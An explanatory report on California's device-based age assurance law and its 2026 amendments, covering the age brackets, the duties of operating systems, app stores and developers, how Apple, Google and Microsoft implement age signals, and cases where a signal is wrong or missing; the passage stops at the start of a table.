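# Device-based age assurance in California's 2026 child safety laws

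## The September 2026 laws and the main kinds of age check

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed 13 laws meant to protect children online. Several of them limit what social media platforms, AI chatbots and other services may offer to young users, so a company that wants to treat adults differently needs a way to tell who is young. The Digital Age Assurance Act (DAAA), which the legislature passed in 2025 as Assembly Bill (AB) 1043, created a system for this called device-based age assurance. Someone enters an age when setting up a phone, tablet or computer, the operating system stores it, and the apps on the device receive the user's age range. One of the 13 new laws amends the DAAA, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

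### The 13 laws

Newsom signed the package at a children's museum near San Francisco. Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, was among the guests, according to The American Bazaar's *California Gov. Newsom signs 13 laws targeting social media, AI risks* (2026). Newsom said in a statement that "as innovation moves faster our protections must keep pace", as quoted in MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had settled a lawsuit in which California and 28 other states accused it of designing features to addict children. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks* (2026) put the settlement at up to $18 billion, and the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters put it at up to $17 billion.

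The table lists seven of the 13 laws, including all four that Orrick, a law firm that tracks state online safety laws, connects with the DAAA. AB stands for Assembly Bill and SB for Senate Bill.

| Law | What it does | Does it depend on a user's age? | Link to the DAAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 | Bars platforms from giving young users "addictive" features such as autoplay and feeds selected from data about the user | Yes: under 16 | Names it as the first way to learn a user's age |
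| AB 1856 | Revises the device age signal | Yes: the signal reports the user's age range | Amends it |
| AB 2246 | Replaces the state's 2022 design code for services that children are likely to use | Yes: under 18 | Names it as one of two options |
| SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Sets safety rules for companion chatbots, meaning AI systems with human-like replies that can sustain a relationship over several conversations | Yes: under 18 | Names it as one of two options |
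| SB 867 | Bans toys with companion chatbots for four years | No: it depends on the age for which the maker designs the toy | None reported |
| AB 1946 | Widens platforms' duties on child sexual abuse material | No | None reported |
| Liability law | Penalises large social media companies up to $1 million per child for negligent harm | Only in that the harmed person is a child | None reported |

The package also extends the state's protections against child sexual abuse material to AI-generated and digitally altered images, The American Bazaar reported. Those protections depend on the age of the person depicted, not the age of the person using the device, so the device signal is relevant to only some of the laws Newsom signed. It is relevant to AB 1709 and SB 1119, which CalMatters called the most notable of the 13.

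### Declared age, age estimation and age verification

Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age or age range. The methods differ considerably in what they require from users and in how reliable their results are.

A declared age is an age or birth date that someone gives and nobody checks. For example, a parent might enter a ten-year-old's birth date when setting up a tablet, or a website visitor might click a button to say she is over 18.

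Age estimation infers an age or age range from a person's face, behaviour or account data. For example, a service may ask for a selfie and use software to estimate whether the person is older than 18. Users don't have to produce a document, but the estimate has a margin of error, and people close to the age limit are the most likely to be misclassified.

Age verification establishes a user's age from a document or a trusted record, such as when a user uploads a driver's licence and the service reads the birth date. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in its review *Examining California's new tech-related laws* that age-check laws proposed elsewhere push companies to collect licences, passports, biometrics and credit-card details to avoid liability.

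The California signal carries a declared age, a method Orrick describes as "self-reported". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the operating system must require an account holder "to indicate the birth date, age, or both" of the device's primary user. The account holder is an adult or, for a child's device, a parent or guardian. The text does not require anyone to check the entry when it is made, but a developer with strong evidence of a different age must go by that evidence.

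Officials and the press often use terms that suggest a stricter check. The legislature titled AB 1856 "Age verification signals". When Newsom signed the original act, his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), listed "age verification" among the new requirements. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* used the same phrase in its headline, although the article explained that parents supply their children's ages and that users need no photo ID. Drafters of the newer laws have not settled on one word. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a draft of AB 1709 required platforms to "verify" a user's age while referring them to the DAAA's signal. According to Orrick's summary, AB 2246 has businesses "estimate" age through the same act. In both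 cases, the platform gets a birthday or an age that somebody typed in.

Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* noted that some critics go further and say the arrangement is not age assurance at all. That depends on whether the term should imply some proof. A declared age counts in the broad sense given above, but it is weak evidence, even when a statute's title includes the word "verification".

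### Where a check can sit

Any of these methods can run in several places, and where it runs determines who handles the data and how often a person has to be checked.

A website or app can check its users' ages itself, using a method suited to its own risks or one that the law requires. The drawback is that people who use many services may have to give each one a document or a face scan.

An app store can check a user's age once, before the user downloads anything. The App Store Accountability Acts in Texas and Utah take this approach by requiring store operators to verify ages and obtain parental consent, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained in *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025).

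California moved the age question to the operating system. A single entry at setup covers every app on the device, and the apps receive an age bracket instead of a birth date. Unlike the Texas and Utah laws, the California act doesn't require parental consent for downloads. A weakness of this approach is that the signal describes only one user, though a device may have several.

Age checks based in the operating system also work poorly for the open web. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis from May, described a draft with a parallel signal for browsers and for websites that other laws require to check ages. Bill versions collected by CalMatters (2026) show that lawmakers later removed browser providers and website operators. The final act covers a developer's own website when it belongs with an app, but not a site with no app in a covered store.

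The last option is a credential that the user holds. An issuer that already knows her age, such as a government office or a bank, gives her a digital proof, usually stored in an app on her phone. She shows it to sites that check ages, and a well-designed credential can prove she is over a certain age without revealing her name or birth date. Europe's common age-check system follows this design.

An age check can be strict or lax wherever it happens. An operating system could require a passport, and an app store could accept a typed birthday. People who argue about "device-based" checks often have different combinations of location and evidence in mind, so it helps to ask where a proposed check happens and what evidence it requires.

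### From the design code to the 2026 package

The 2026 package returns to subjects California had legislated on since 2022, with each step leaving a gap that lawmakers later tried to fill. In 2022 Newsom signed AB 2273, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which told online platforms to consider the best interests of child users and to set privacy and safety defaults accordingly (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children’s Online Data and Privacy*, 2022). Two years later, SB 976 prohibited platforms from knowingly providing an addictive feed to a minor without parental consent (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction*, 2024). Because the ban covered only platforms that acted "knowingly", a platform that never asked about age could say that it did not know. AB 1043 addressed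 that problem in October 2025. It passed the legislature unanimously, with support from Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI, after senators had removed its parental controls. On the same day, Newsom signed a first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could rule out certain harms. *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes the 2026 package as the work of lawmakers who had learned from years of litigation. The clearest example is AB 2246, which repeals the 2022 code, parts of which had failed in court, and replaces it with a new version.

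### In what sense the signal is the standard

The device signal has become California's standard method of age assurance because other laws refer to it, although no California law declares it the standard.

The DAAA requires operating systems to produce an age bracket and requires developers, the companies behind the apps, to request it. The act then treats a developer that has received the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, which triggers duties under other laws. It does not itself restrict what children can access. The sponsors intended it to support other laws. California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, called the act a "signaling infrastructure" that developers could use to comply with other California laws requiring age verification. Its effect therefore depends on the laws that use it, and three of the 2026 laws do so by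 name.

According to Orrick, a platform covered by AB 1709 establishes a user's age through the DAAA's age signal, and if it cannot, it turns to the age rules in SB 976. AB 2246 and SB 1119 let a business either learn users' ages through the DAAA or give every user the protections meant for children. The second option may be simpler for a service with mostly young users, but the operator of a general-purpose chatbot with many adult users has a strong commercial reason to prefer the signal.

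The signal has four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators took the dividing lines from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. AB 1709 applies below age 16 and the other two laws below 18, so a company can use the bracket to determine whether its duties under each law apply, without needing an exact age.

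The age tests in two older laws, SB 976 and AB 56, are less clearly linked to the DAAA. From 1 January 2027, SB 976 replaces its test of what a platform knows with a requirement that the platform has "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor, under regulations from the state's Attorney General. AB 56, a 2025 law, requires platforms with addictive feeds to show a mental health warning unless they have reasonably determined that the user is over 17. Orrick's tracker, updated on 10 November 2026, does not tie either test to the DAAA, and it lists the regulations as still to come.

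A signal of "18 or over" arguably satisfies those tests, because the DAAA requires a developer to treat the signal as the primary indicator of a user's age range and to use it in complying with applicable law. But a regulator could decide that an unverified birthday is too weak a basis for a reasonable determination. Until the Attorney General settles the matter, a platform with an addictive feed can follow the signal for AB 1709 and still be unsure whether it complies with SB 976.

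### Duties from January to July 2027

Nearly all of these duties begin within the same six months. The dates below come from the enacted text of AB 1856 and from Orrick's tracker. Court challenges to SB 976 may still change its date.

| Date | Who | What they must do | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operating system providers | Ask for the primary user's age or birth date at account setup and send the age bracket on request | DAAA |
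| 1 January 2027 | Developers | Request the signal when a user downloads and launches an app | DAAA |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with addictive feeds | Withhold addictive features from users under 16, or keep those users out | AB 1709 |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with addictive feeds | Reasonably determine who is not a minor; show the health warning | SB 976; AB 56 |
| 1 January 2027 | Services that children are likely to use | Follow the new design code | AB 2246 |
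| 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbot operators | Begin to comply with Adam's Law, apart from the items due in July | SB 1119 |
| 1 January 2027 | Toy makers and sellers | Stop making and selling chatbot toys for children under 16, until 1 January 2031 | SB 867 |
| Before 1 July 2027 | Operating system providers | Offer an age screen on devices whose setup was complete before 1 January | DAAA |
| Before 1 July 2027 | Developers | Request the signal for apps that users downloaded before 1 January, if the last update came in 2026 or later | DAAA |
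| By 1 July 2027 | Chatbot operators that admit minors | Have a further list of protections for minors in place | SB 1119 |
| From 1 July 2027 | Chatbot operators | Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | SB 243 |

The order of these dates creates a difficulty because most people who go online in California on 1 January 2027 will use a device they set up earlier, and operating system providers have until the end of June to put an age screen on those devices. The setup screen on a new device "requires" the account holder to indicate an age, but the screen on an existing device only "allows" it, so a parent who ignores the prompt breaks no rule and the device may have no age to report.

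AB 1709 applies from January 1. For up to six months after that, and for longer in households that never fill in the screen, platforms will have duties to users under 16 even though many devices send no information about them. In those cases, platforms will have to fall back on the age rules in SB 976, whose details depend on regulations the Attorney General has not yet issued.

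## How a device tells an app its user's age bracket

The DAAA, whose enacted text is on GovBuddy, gives duties to three kinds of company that handle the age signal. An operating system provider develops, licenses or controls the software that runs a phone, tablet or computer, as Apple does for the iPhone. A covered app store is a public website, app or service where people download apps from outside developers. A developer owns an app in such a store or controls its hosting. One company can be all three. Google, for example, controls Android, runs the Play store and owns YouTube.

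### From the setup screen to the app

The provider of any operating system that runs on a device and has an account setup feature must ask for the primary user's birth date or age, on a screen that is accessible. The California Legislature's 2025 text defined a "user" as a child, although one of its four age brackets was for adults. AB 1856 removed that definition, so an adult who sets up her own phone must also answer.

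The operating system converts the age or birth date entered for the user into an age bracket. If it has a birth date, it can move the user up a bracket when she turns 13, 16 or 18. It can't do this from an age alone, because an age doesn't show when her next birthday falls, and the act has no rule for updating the entry. A provider can avoid this problem by asking for a birth date, which the act allows.

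Only the company behind the setup screen should receive the birth date, according to *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a draft of the original act.

Under a duty added by AB 1856, an app store must request the signal from the operating system provider and pass it to any developer that asks. An April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), called this "a clear implicit requirement" of the original act. When Apple or Google runs both the operating system and the store, the request stays within the company. The duty matters more for independent stores, such as a games store on a Windows PC, because the 2025 text did not expressly require them to relay the signal.

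The developer must request the signal from the app store or the operating system provider when a user downloads and launches the app. The 2025 act defined a developer as anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" an app. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* called this definition somewhat circuitous. The amended definition is narrower and no longer seems to cover a contractor that only maintains the code of someone else's app.

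An app has to request the signal almost regardless of what it does, so the requirement covers a weather app as well as a dating app that already bars minors. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and streaming services, wanted developers to be able to avoid the act altogether by telling app stores to keep minors away from their apps. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw some appeal in this for adult-only content. But they objected that any developer unwilling to deal with the legal duties owed to minors could then shut minors out, which would take the decision away from families.

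After a user has created an account, the developer does not have to request the signal at every login, although it may ask periodically.

The operating system provider must answer requests through a "reasonably consistent real-time application programming interface". An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed way for one program to request data from another. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, some companies had asked for more detail on the exchange, and the bill's author responded by specifying when the developer asks and the provider answers. The legislature set no technical standard for the interface, so each provider designs its own, and a developer with apps on iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers has to work with three.

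A developer that receives the signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age bracket, even if it ignores the signal. That knowledge also applies to the developer's website if users can create accounts there for the same service. For example, a video company that learns from a teenager's phone that she is between 13 and 15 can't treat her as an adult when she signs in on a laptop.

### What companies may not do with the signal

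An operating system provider may send only the minimum information necessary to comply with the act, and a developer may not request more than that. Neither may share the signal with a third party for any purpose the act does not require, so a developer could not pass a user's age bracket to an advertising company.

The act's rule on sharing applies to operating system providers, not to app stores. Apple, Google and Microsoft must still follow it when they run stores, because they are also operating system providers, but an independent store does not have to. AB 1856 partly closes this gap by barring anyone from requesting a signal from a provider or a store unless the DAAA or another law requires the request. An advertiser that asked an independent store for users' age brackets would break that rule, but a store that volunteered them might not be breaking any rule in this act.

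AB 1856 also forbids any company subject to the act from prompting users to change their age information. Without this rule, an app that lost features for younger users could send them to the settings screen and suggest entering an older age. The rule does not stop users from changing the entry on their own. In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an earlier analysis that said a user "cannot later" modify the signal, but the enacted text contains no such restriction. Who can edit the age depends on how each provider designs its settings.

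The remaining prohibitions concern competition. A provider or store must restrict its own apps at least as much as it restricts other companies' apps, so Google could not exempt YouTube from a rule it applies to TikTok. It also may not compete against another company using data it collected from that company while complying with the act.

### Why the brackets divide at 13, 16 and 18

The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 had six brackets, including three for children under 13 (under 5, 5 to 9 and 10 to 12). The Senate reduced the number on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis *Age verification signals* (2025). Each of the three remaining cut-offs matches an age limit in at least one other law.

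| Cut-off | Law | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (federal) | Special rules for users under 13 |
| 13 and 16 | California Consumer Privacy Act | Permission to sell or share personal information: from a parent for a child under 13, from the user at 13 to 15 |
| 16 | AB 1709 | The ban on addictive features |
| 18 | SB 976 | Parental consent for addictive feeds |
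| 18 | AB 56 | The mental health warning |
| 18 | AB 2246 and SB 1119 | The design code and the chatbot rules |

The age signal can affect an ordinary app through the California Consumer Privacy Act, which limits the sale of a user's personal information when a business has actual knowledge that the user is under 16. Under the DAAA, a developer that receives the signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age bracket. If a weather app's developer sells location data, for example, it needs permission from a user whose signal is "13 to 15" before selling that user's data, even if the app has no feed or chatbot.

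The brackets are not enough to apply a law whose age limit falls inside one of them. If California set a rule for children under 14, a developer could not tell from the signal whether a user in the 13 to 15 bracket was covered. The act requires these four brackets "at a minimum", so providers can send finer ones. But it also requires them to send only the minimum information necessary to comply, and a regulator could read that as ruling out finer brackets.

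### Devices set up before 2027

By the end of June 2027, operating system providers must offer the age screen on older devices, and developers must request a signal for apps already installed on them. Under the 2025 text, developers had to request the signal from an app store, but AB 1856 also lets them request it from the operating system provider.

The act does not specify whether the developer's request or the provider's age screen must come first. If a developer makes its request in February but the provider doesn't offer the age screen on older phones until June, the developer gets no bracket in February. It has made the required request, and the act does not clearly require another, although it permits periodic requests. A developer that wants to know its users' ages would do better to wait for the screen or ask again once it appears.

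The ordinary rule applies to new downloads from the first day. If someone installs an app in January on a phone from 2024, the developer must request a signal immediately, even though the phone may have no age to report. The July deadline does not apply to an app that was already on the phone and was last updated in 2025. Its developer would have to request a signal only if someone downloaded it again.

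### Penalties

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under the act. The maximum per affected child is $2,500 for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, and a court can also order a company to stop. The Senate Judiciary Committee described these sums as modest, but a developer that failed to request the signal for 10,000 children could owe up to $25 million if it was negligent and up to $75 million if the failure was intentional.

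Because the act sets penalties per affected child, a failure that affected only adult users would seem to expose a company to a court order but not a fine. The act also protects companies that make a good faith effort to comply from liability for an erroneous signal.

### Apple, Google and Microsoft

All three companies have built interfaces that give apps a user's age range, but none was built to California's specification. Much of their documentation describes voluntary sharing or laws elsewhere, and each system would need changes or particular settings to comply with the DAAA.

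Apple's developer guide *Declared Age Range* describes an interface of the same name. An app requests the user's age range, and the system returns the one that the user or a parent has declared. Apple says the declaration may have been confirmed by credit card, government ID or another method. In a Family Sharing group, which links a family's Apple accounts, a parent can choose whether the device always shares a child's age range, asks the child each time, or never shares it.

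The DAAA rules out the last of these choices, because the operating system provider must give the signal to a developer that requests it. Apple already has a way to make sharing compulsory. Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for apps in Utah, Louisiana and Australia* reported that apps would receive age categories on request in Utah from 6 May 2026 and in Louisiana from 1 July. An app can also use the interface to check whether a particular user has to share.

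According to Apple's documentation, as quoted in *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer forum, people in some regulated regions "can't decline" to share their age range. In tests by the developer who wrote the post, the interface reported that sharing was required for certain Texas users, but they could still decline. This is a single report and may describe a fault that Apple has since fixed. If users in California could also decline, an app could make the request the law requires and receive no age range.

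Macs are a further difficulty because the DAAA covers computers as well as phones. Another developer on the forum quoted Apple's explanation that macOS reports every user as outside the age rules because it doesn't require age assurance. A Mac app could still request a declared age range, but in some regions the request returned an error. Apple would have to change that behaviour for Macs in California.

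Google's interface, Play Age Signals, is part of the Play store, not Android. Its default ranges match California's four brackets, according to Google's *Understand age signals responses*. A developer can replace them with up to three minimum ages of its own, at least two years apart. An app that chose 13 and 17, for example, would receive a range of 13 to 16 for many teenagers and could not determine which of them were under 16, the limit in California's AB 1709.

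The interface also reports where an age came from. One label covers ages that users gave Google, whether or not Google confirmed them, and another covers ages that a parent manages. Two more show that Google used evidence such as a credit card, a selfie or a government ID, but they appear only in places like Texas where verification is mandatory. In a place that requires sharing but not verification, as California will, an adult who has shown Google her ID gets the same label as one who only typed a birth date. The DAAA does not require any of these labels, and it is debatable whether they fit within the minimum information that a provider may send.

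Google's default, like Apple's, is voluntary sharing. In July 2026 Google announced that it would extend the interface to users worldwide later in the year, and that age ranges are "never shared by default". A parent decides whether to share the age range in Family Link, Google's app for managing a child's account, and the choice applies to every app that uses the interface. Google's *Request age signals* describes a separate setting for regions where the law makes sharing mandatory, which Google would need to apply to California. By July, Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* (2026) listed live responses in Brazil and for Texas accounts created after 28 May, and Google promised updates before other states' laws took effect.

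Some of Google's other terms fit the DAAA poorly:

- **Other stores.** Google's *Play Age Signals overview* limits the interface to apps that Google Play updates. The DAAA requires an operating system provider to answer developers in any covered store, including an independent store on an Android phone.
- **Websites.** The same terms allow only the requesting app to use the information. Under the DAAA, the developer's knowledge of the user's age extends to its website.
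- **Birthdays.** Google's *Use age signals API*, last updated in August 2026, gives a delay of two to eight weeks between a user's birthday and the update of a stored age range. The DAAA calls for a real-time interface.

Google's ban on using the age signal for advertising or profiling fits the act well. But Google has told developers that it does not require them to use the interface. In California, the act imposes that obligation, and the Attorney General, rather than the Play store, enforces it.

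Microsoft's *Safe Participation Framework* (2026), published the day Newsom signed the 13 laws, presents a new Windows Age API. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Age Signals for Apps* (2026), the API has a function that returns one of five age ranges, because Microsoft divides children under 13 into those under 10 and those from 10 to 12. A second function reports whether anyone has independently verified the age, and it can also report that the user has opted out.

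The DAAA seems both to permit and to discourage finer divisions such as the extra range. If the opt-out lets a user withhold the bracket, it has the same problem as Apple's "never" setting. The interface also requires a signed-in Microsoft account, while the act applies to any operating system with an account setup feature, whatever kind of account the user has. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft had not explained how the functions would work with work or school accounts.

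The interface was also not ready for general use when TechRepublic described it in September. Calls to it returned no usable age information, and Microsoft planned to switch it on later in 2026. The account from Bitdefender, a security software company, differed somewhat from Microsoft's documentation. Bitdefender said the functions were available to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of the system, and would soon reach everyone else. By both accounts, Microsoft still had work to do before 1 January.

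All three systems also differ from the DAAA, which describes a signal about a device's primary user. Apple's and Microsoft's interfaces report the age of the person who is signed in, and Google's reports an age attached to a Google account. On a teenager's own phone, the two approaches give the same result. On a family computer with separate accounts, the companies' approach should identify the right person more often.

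### An example: a 14-year-old's new phone

In February 2027 a father in Sacramento sets up a new Android phone for his daughter, who was born on 12 May 2012. He is the account holder and she is the primary user. She then installs a video app. In this example, Google has made sharing mandatory for users in California.

| What happens | Data that moves | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The father enters his daughter's birth date at setup | 12 May 2012 | Google, as operating system provider |
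| The Play store requests the signal | "13 to 15" | Google, as store operator |
| The daughter downloads and opens the app, and its developer requests the signal | "13 to 15" | The app's developer |

In Google's documented format, the developer would receive a lower age of 13, an upper age of 15, a label indicating that a parent manages the age, and a marker indicating that sharing is mandatory. The father has not shown anyone a document, and the developer has not received the birth date.

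The developer now legally has actual knowledge that its user is between 13 and 15. It can't tell from the signal whether she is 13 or nearly 16, but it doesn't need to, because she is under the limits of 16 and 18 either way. If the app is a covered platform with an addictive feed, AB 1709 applies to her. If the developer wants to sell her personal information, it needs her permission under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The developer may not pass the bracket to an advertiser or suggest that she change her recorded age.

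If she installs a weather app the same afternoon, its developer also requests the signal and receives the same bracket. Her father does not have to enter anything again.

The bracket should change to "16 to 17" on 12 May 2028. If Google keeps the delay described in its current documentation, the new range would reach apps between late May and early July. The video app's developer would learn of the change only by requesting the signal again, which the act allows but does not clearly require. Until it does, it could keep treating her as a 15-year-old.

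## When the signal is wrong, missing or about someone else

The father in the Sacramento example entered the right birth date, and his daughter had the phone to herself. Many households will differ. Children borrow their parents' tablets, teenagers set up phones with false ages, and some devices will send no bracket. The DAAA addresses these situations with rules about which information a developer must rely on and two limits on liability.

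### What a developer must believe and what it legally knows

According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a developer must treat the signal as the "primary indicator" of a user's age range. A developer that has a signal must therefore use it to determine the user's age, even if weaker information, such as a guess based on the videos she watches, suggests another age.

The signal legally gives a company "actual knowledge" of the user's age bracket, which triggers duties under other laws. This happens even if no employee looks at the bracket. The word "actual" is a little misleading, because the rule also applies when the signal is false.

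If a developer has clear and convincing internal information indicating that a user's age is different from the one in the signal, whether lower or higher, it must use that information as the primary indicator of age instead. The developer then has actual knowledge of the age range the information indicates. "Internal" presumably means that the developer already holds the information.

Suppose a phone sends a game company a signal that its user is 16 or 17. The company must rely on that age bracket and is legally considered to know that the player is 16 or 17. The player's mother then adds him to her family account with the company and gives his age as 12. Her statement replaces the signal as the primary indicator of his age, and the company is now legally considered to know that he is under 13.

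The original 2025 act required developers to go by the better information about a user's age, but it did not clearly override the actual knowledge they gained from the signal, so a company could in theory have "known" two different ages for one child. After the Motion Picture Association (MPA) pointed this out, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended AB 1856 in April 2026 so that the better information determines what the developer knows.

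It is still uncertain how strong the information must be. The act gives only a non-exhaustive list of examples, mainly of an account holder telling a developer the age of someone on the account. A judge might borrow the meaning of "clear and convincing evidence" from American courts, where it is a standard of proof between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

One of the examples also contains what looks like an editing mistake. Drafts collected by CalMatters referred to age information that an account holder had shared with "a developer or internet website operator". When lawmakers removed website operators from the bill, they left in the "or", so the law now covers information shared "with a developer or by an account holder". Read literally, this wording could include an age that a child gives for her own profile. The drafts suggest the legislature meant to include only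 information shared by the adult account holder.

### Good faith and shared devices

An operating system provider or app store that makes a good faith effort to comply is not liable for an erroneous signal, or for what a developer does after receiving one. A developer that makes the same effort is not liable for an erroneous signal or for the conduct of the operating system provider that sent it. Both protections take account of the available technology and of reasonable technical limitations or outages.

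The act doesn't define good faith. A provider that asks for a birth date and passes on the matching bracket should qualify even when the parent lied. A provider that pre-filled 1990 as everyone's birth year and let people press "next" would have a harder time qualifying. A developer that ignored clear and convincing information would also struggle to use the defence, because it would have broken a separate duty.

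The DAAA imposes no liability when a shared device or app is used by someone other than the person the signal describes. An April draft protected only operating system providers, app stores and developers. The final version drops that list but adds the word "shared", which the act doesn't define. A phone that a mother hands down to her son without resetting it is arguably not shared, and companies would then have to rely on good faith to avoid liability.

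The two protections may also differ in scope. The shared-device rule limits only liability under the DAAA itself, so it does not protect a platform from claims under AB 1709 or SB 1119. The good-faith clause provides that a company "shall not be liable for an erroneous signal", without specifying a law. A platform accused of giving a 14-year-old an addictive feed could argue that the clause protects it from that claim too. The state could reply that the clause is in the section on the DAAA's own penalties and applies only to them. This disagreement matters much more than the DAAA's fines, since the signal is mainly meant for use under other laws.

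### A family tablet registered to an adult

A father sets up a tablet with his own age and leaves it in the living room. When his nine-year-old daughter opens a video app, the app's developer receives the signal "18 or over".

When a daughter uses her father's tablet, the signal is accurate because it describes the father, who is the tablet's primary user. The developer has actual knowledge of his age range but not hers, and the shared-device rule protects the developer from a DAAA penalty. But the daughter gets the adult version of the app unless the developer has some other reason to know about her.

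The act doesn't define "primary user". The Assembly privacy committee expected that a child was unlikely to be the primary user of a device on which several people have subaccounts. That reading helps companies more than children, because the signal then doesn't protect a child who has no device of her own. In a letter opposing AB 1856, EFF (2026) argued that fixed brackets burden low-income households most, because people of different ages may use the same device. The final act still assigns one primary user to each device.

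The signal can also cause an app to treat an adult as a child. If the father registers the tablet to his daughter, a social media app on it may treat her mother as a child under 13. The mother could use her own phone instead, or she could sign in to an account that already holds her age, which might give the developer clear and convincing information that she is an adult.

The daughter could exploit that remedy by opening an account in the same app and claiming to be 41. The act's examples assume that the person supplying an age is a real account holder, meaning an adult or a parent, but an app often can't tell. If developers accept any age typed into an app, children will be able to override the signal whenever they find it inconvenient, but if developers reject typed ages, parents will be stuck with their children's settings. A long-standing account with a payment history is better evidence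 than a new one, and a cautious developer would probably treat them differently.

### A child's profile in a parent's streaming account

Streaming services were the main reason for the 2026 amendments. A household typically pays for one account, creates a profile for each person, and watches on several devices. During the debate over the 2025 bill, the MPA warned that device-based checks could cause confusion in such homes. Biometric Update's *California law puts age checks on devices* repeated the MPA's example of parents and children with separate Netflix profiles under one account.

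Suppose a mother creates a profile with her eight-year-old son's age, and he watches on her phone, which signals that the user is an adult. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations used almost the same example to explain that, under the amendment, the age on a child's profile is clear and convincing information that overrides the signal. The service must treat him as under 13 while he uses his profile. When his mother switches to her own, the profile and the signal both indicate an adult.

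The same rule applies on the boy's tablet. If his father signs in there and picks his own profile, the father's age on the account replaces the tablet's "under 13" signal.

A profile labelled "Kids" with no age attached is a less certain case. In August lawmakers added a reference to "account settings established by the primary account holder", which seems aimed at such cases. But the developer needs an age range, and the label doesn't distinguish a 7-year-old from a 13-year-old. If the boy clicks on his mother's profile, the service has no better information about him, and the shared-device rule applies because he is using a shared app as someone else.

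The amendment did not satisfy the MPA. The group accepted that the bill partly addressed family accounts, but its members wanted to rely first on their own customer data. Under the final act, a streaming service must still request the signal and may depart from it only when its own information is strong enough.

### A 15-year-old who sets up a phone as an adult

A 15-year-old boy buys a used phone, resets it, and enters a birth date that makes him 19. He doesn't meet the act's definition of an account holder, who must be an adult or a parent. But the act doesn't require anyone to check, and it doesn't require users to tell the truth, so he faces no penalty under it.

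Every app he downloads receives "18 or over", so he gets whatever those apps offer adults. Legally, the developers now have actual knowledge that he is an adult, although he is not. The shared-device rule is irrelevant because he is the phone's only user, so the developers depend on the good-faith clause. That defence would probably succeed, because they requested the signal and believed it, as the act requires.

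The boy's parents could correct the entry if they found out. A developer could also have information that contradicts the signal, perhaps because his mother had listed him as 15 on a family account. The developer would have a duty to act on that information. An operating system provider has no equivalent duty to correct a signal, but it might struggle to claim good faith if it kept sending an age it knew to be false.

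A company that both provides the operating system and develops apps may hold conflicting records of a child's age. For example, Google may have a child's real birth date in an older account while his new Android phone reports that he is an adult. As the developer of YouTube, Google would arguably have to use the older record if it could tell that both accounts belonged to the same boy. The act doesn't address whether information held in one part of a company counts as "internal" to another.

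How often children give false ages, and how much that undermines the system, is a separate question taken up later.

### An app whose data suggests that the user is 12

The hardest case for a developer is a user who behaves like a 12-year-old but has an "18 or over" signal. The right response depends on what other information the developer has about the user's age and how reliable it is.

If a parent has told the developer that the user is 12, that overrides the age signal. If the user gave her own age as 12 when she signed up, that probably overrides it too. People online have much more reason to overstate their age than to understate it, so her statement is fairly persuasive even though it doesn't come from the account holder.

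Inferences are harder to judge. The girl might follow accounts popular with children and mention her sixth-grade teacher, or the developer's age estimation software might put her between 10 and 14. One post about a teacher proves little, because the writer could be a parent or a teaching assistant. A year of posts about school, a birthday message with the number 12, and a consistent age estimate would together be much stronger evidence. The act sets no numerical threshold, so a developer can't know in advance whether, say, an estimate with 90% confidence is enough.

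A company's own conduct could settle some of these cases. If it groups the girl with children when recommending games, it will have trouble arguing that the same data was too weak a basis for protecting her. The act separately forbids a developer to "willfully disregard" clear and convincing information, and doing so could be an intentional violation, which carries the higher penalty.

Developers do not have to look for evidence that contradicts the signal. The act requires no scanning of users' messages or faces, and no collection of personal information beyond what the signal needs. This gives developers an incentive to learn less about users' ages, since a company that never estimates ages will seldom hold evidence strong enough to contradict the signal. In July 2026, EFF predicted the opposite, that the threat of fines would push operating systems and app stores to verify ages. The final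 text gives that prediction limited support. Providers already had a good-faith defence, and the August amendments extended one to developers, so the DAAA alone gives companies little reason to demand documents from users. Other laws might give them more reason to do so.

A developer that doubts the signal but has no clear proof that it is wrong must still treat it as the primary indicator of age. Nothing in the act seems to stop the developer from giving the user a safer version of the app. It could also check the user's age itself, because the ban on requesting extra information covers only requests to operating system providers and app stores. It should word the check carefully, though, since it may not prompt users to change their age information. "Please confirm your age" may be acceptable, while "Is your phone's age setting wrong?" looks riskier.

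### Where no signal arrives

In other situations there is no bracket to believe or dispute. Most of the gaps in this table follow from the act's definitions.

| Situation | Why the developer or website gets no bracket |
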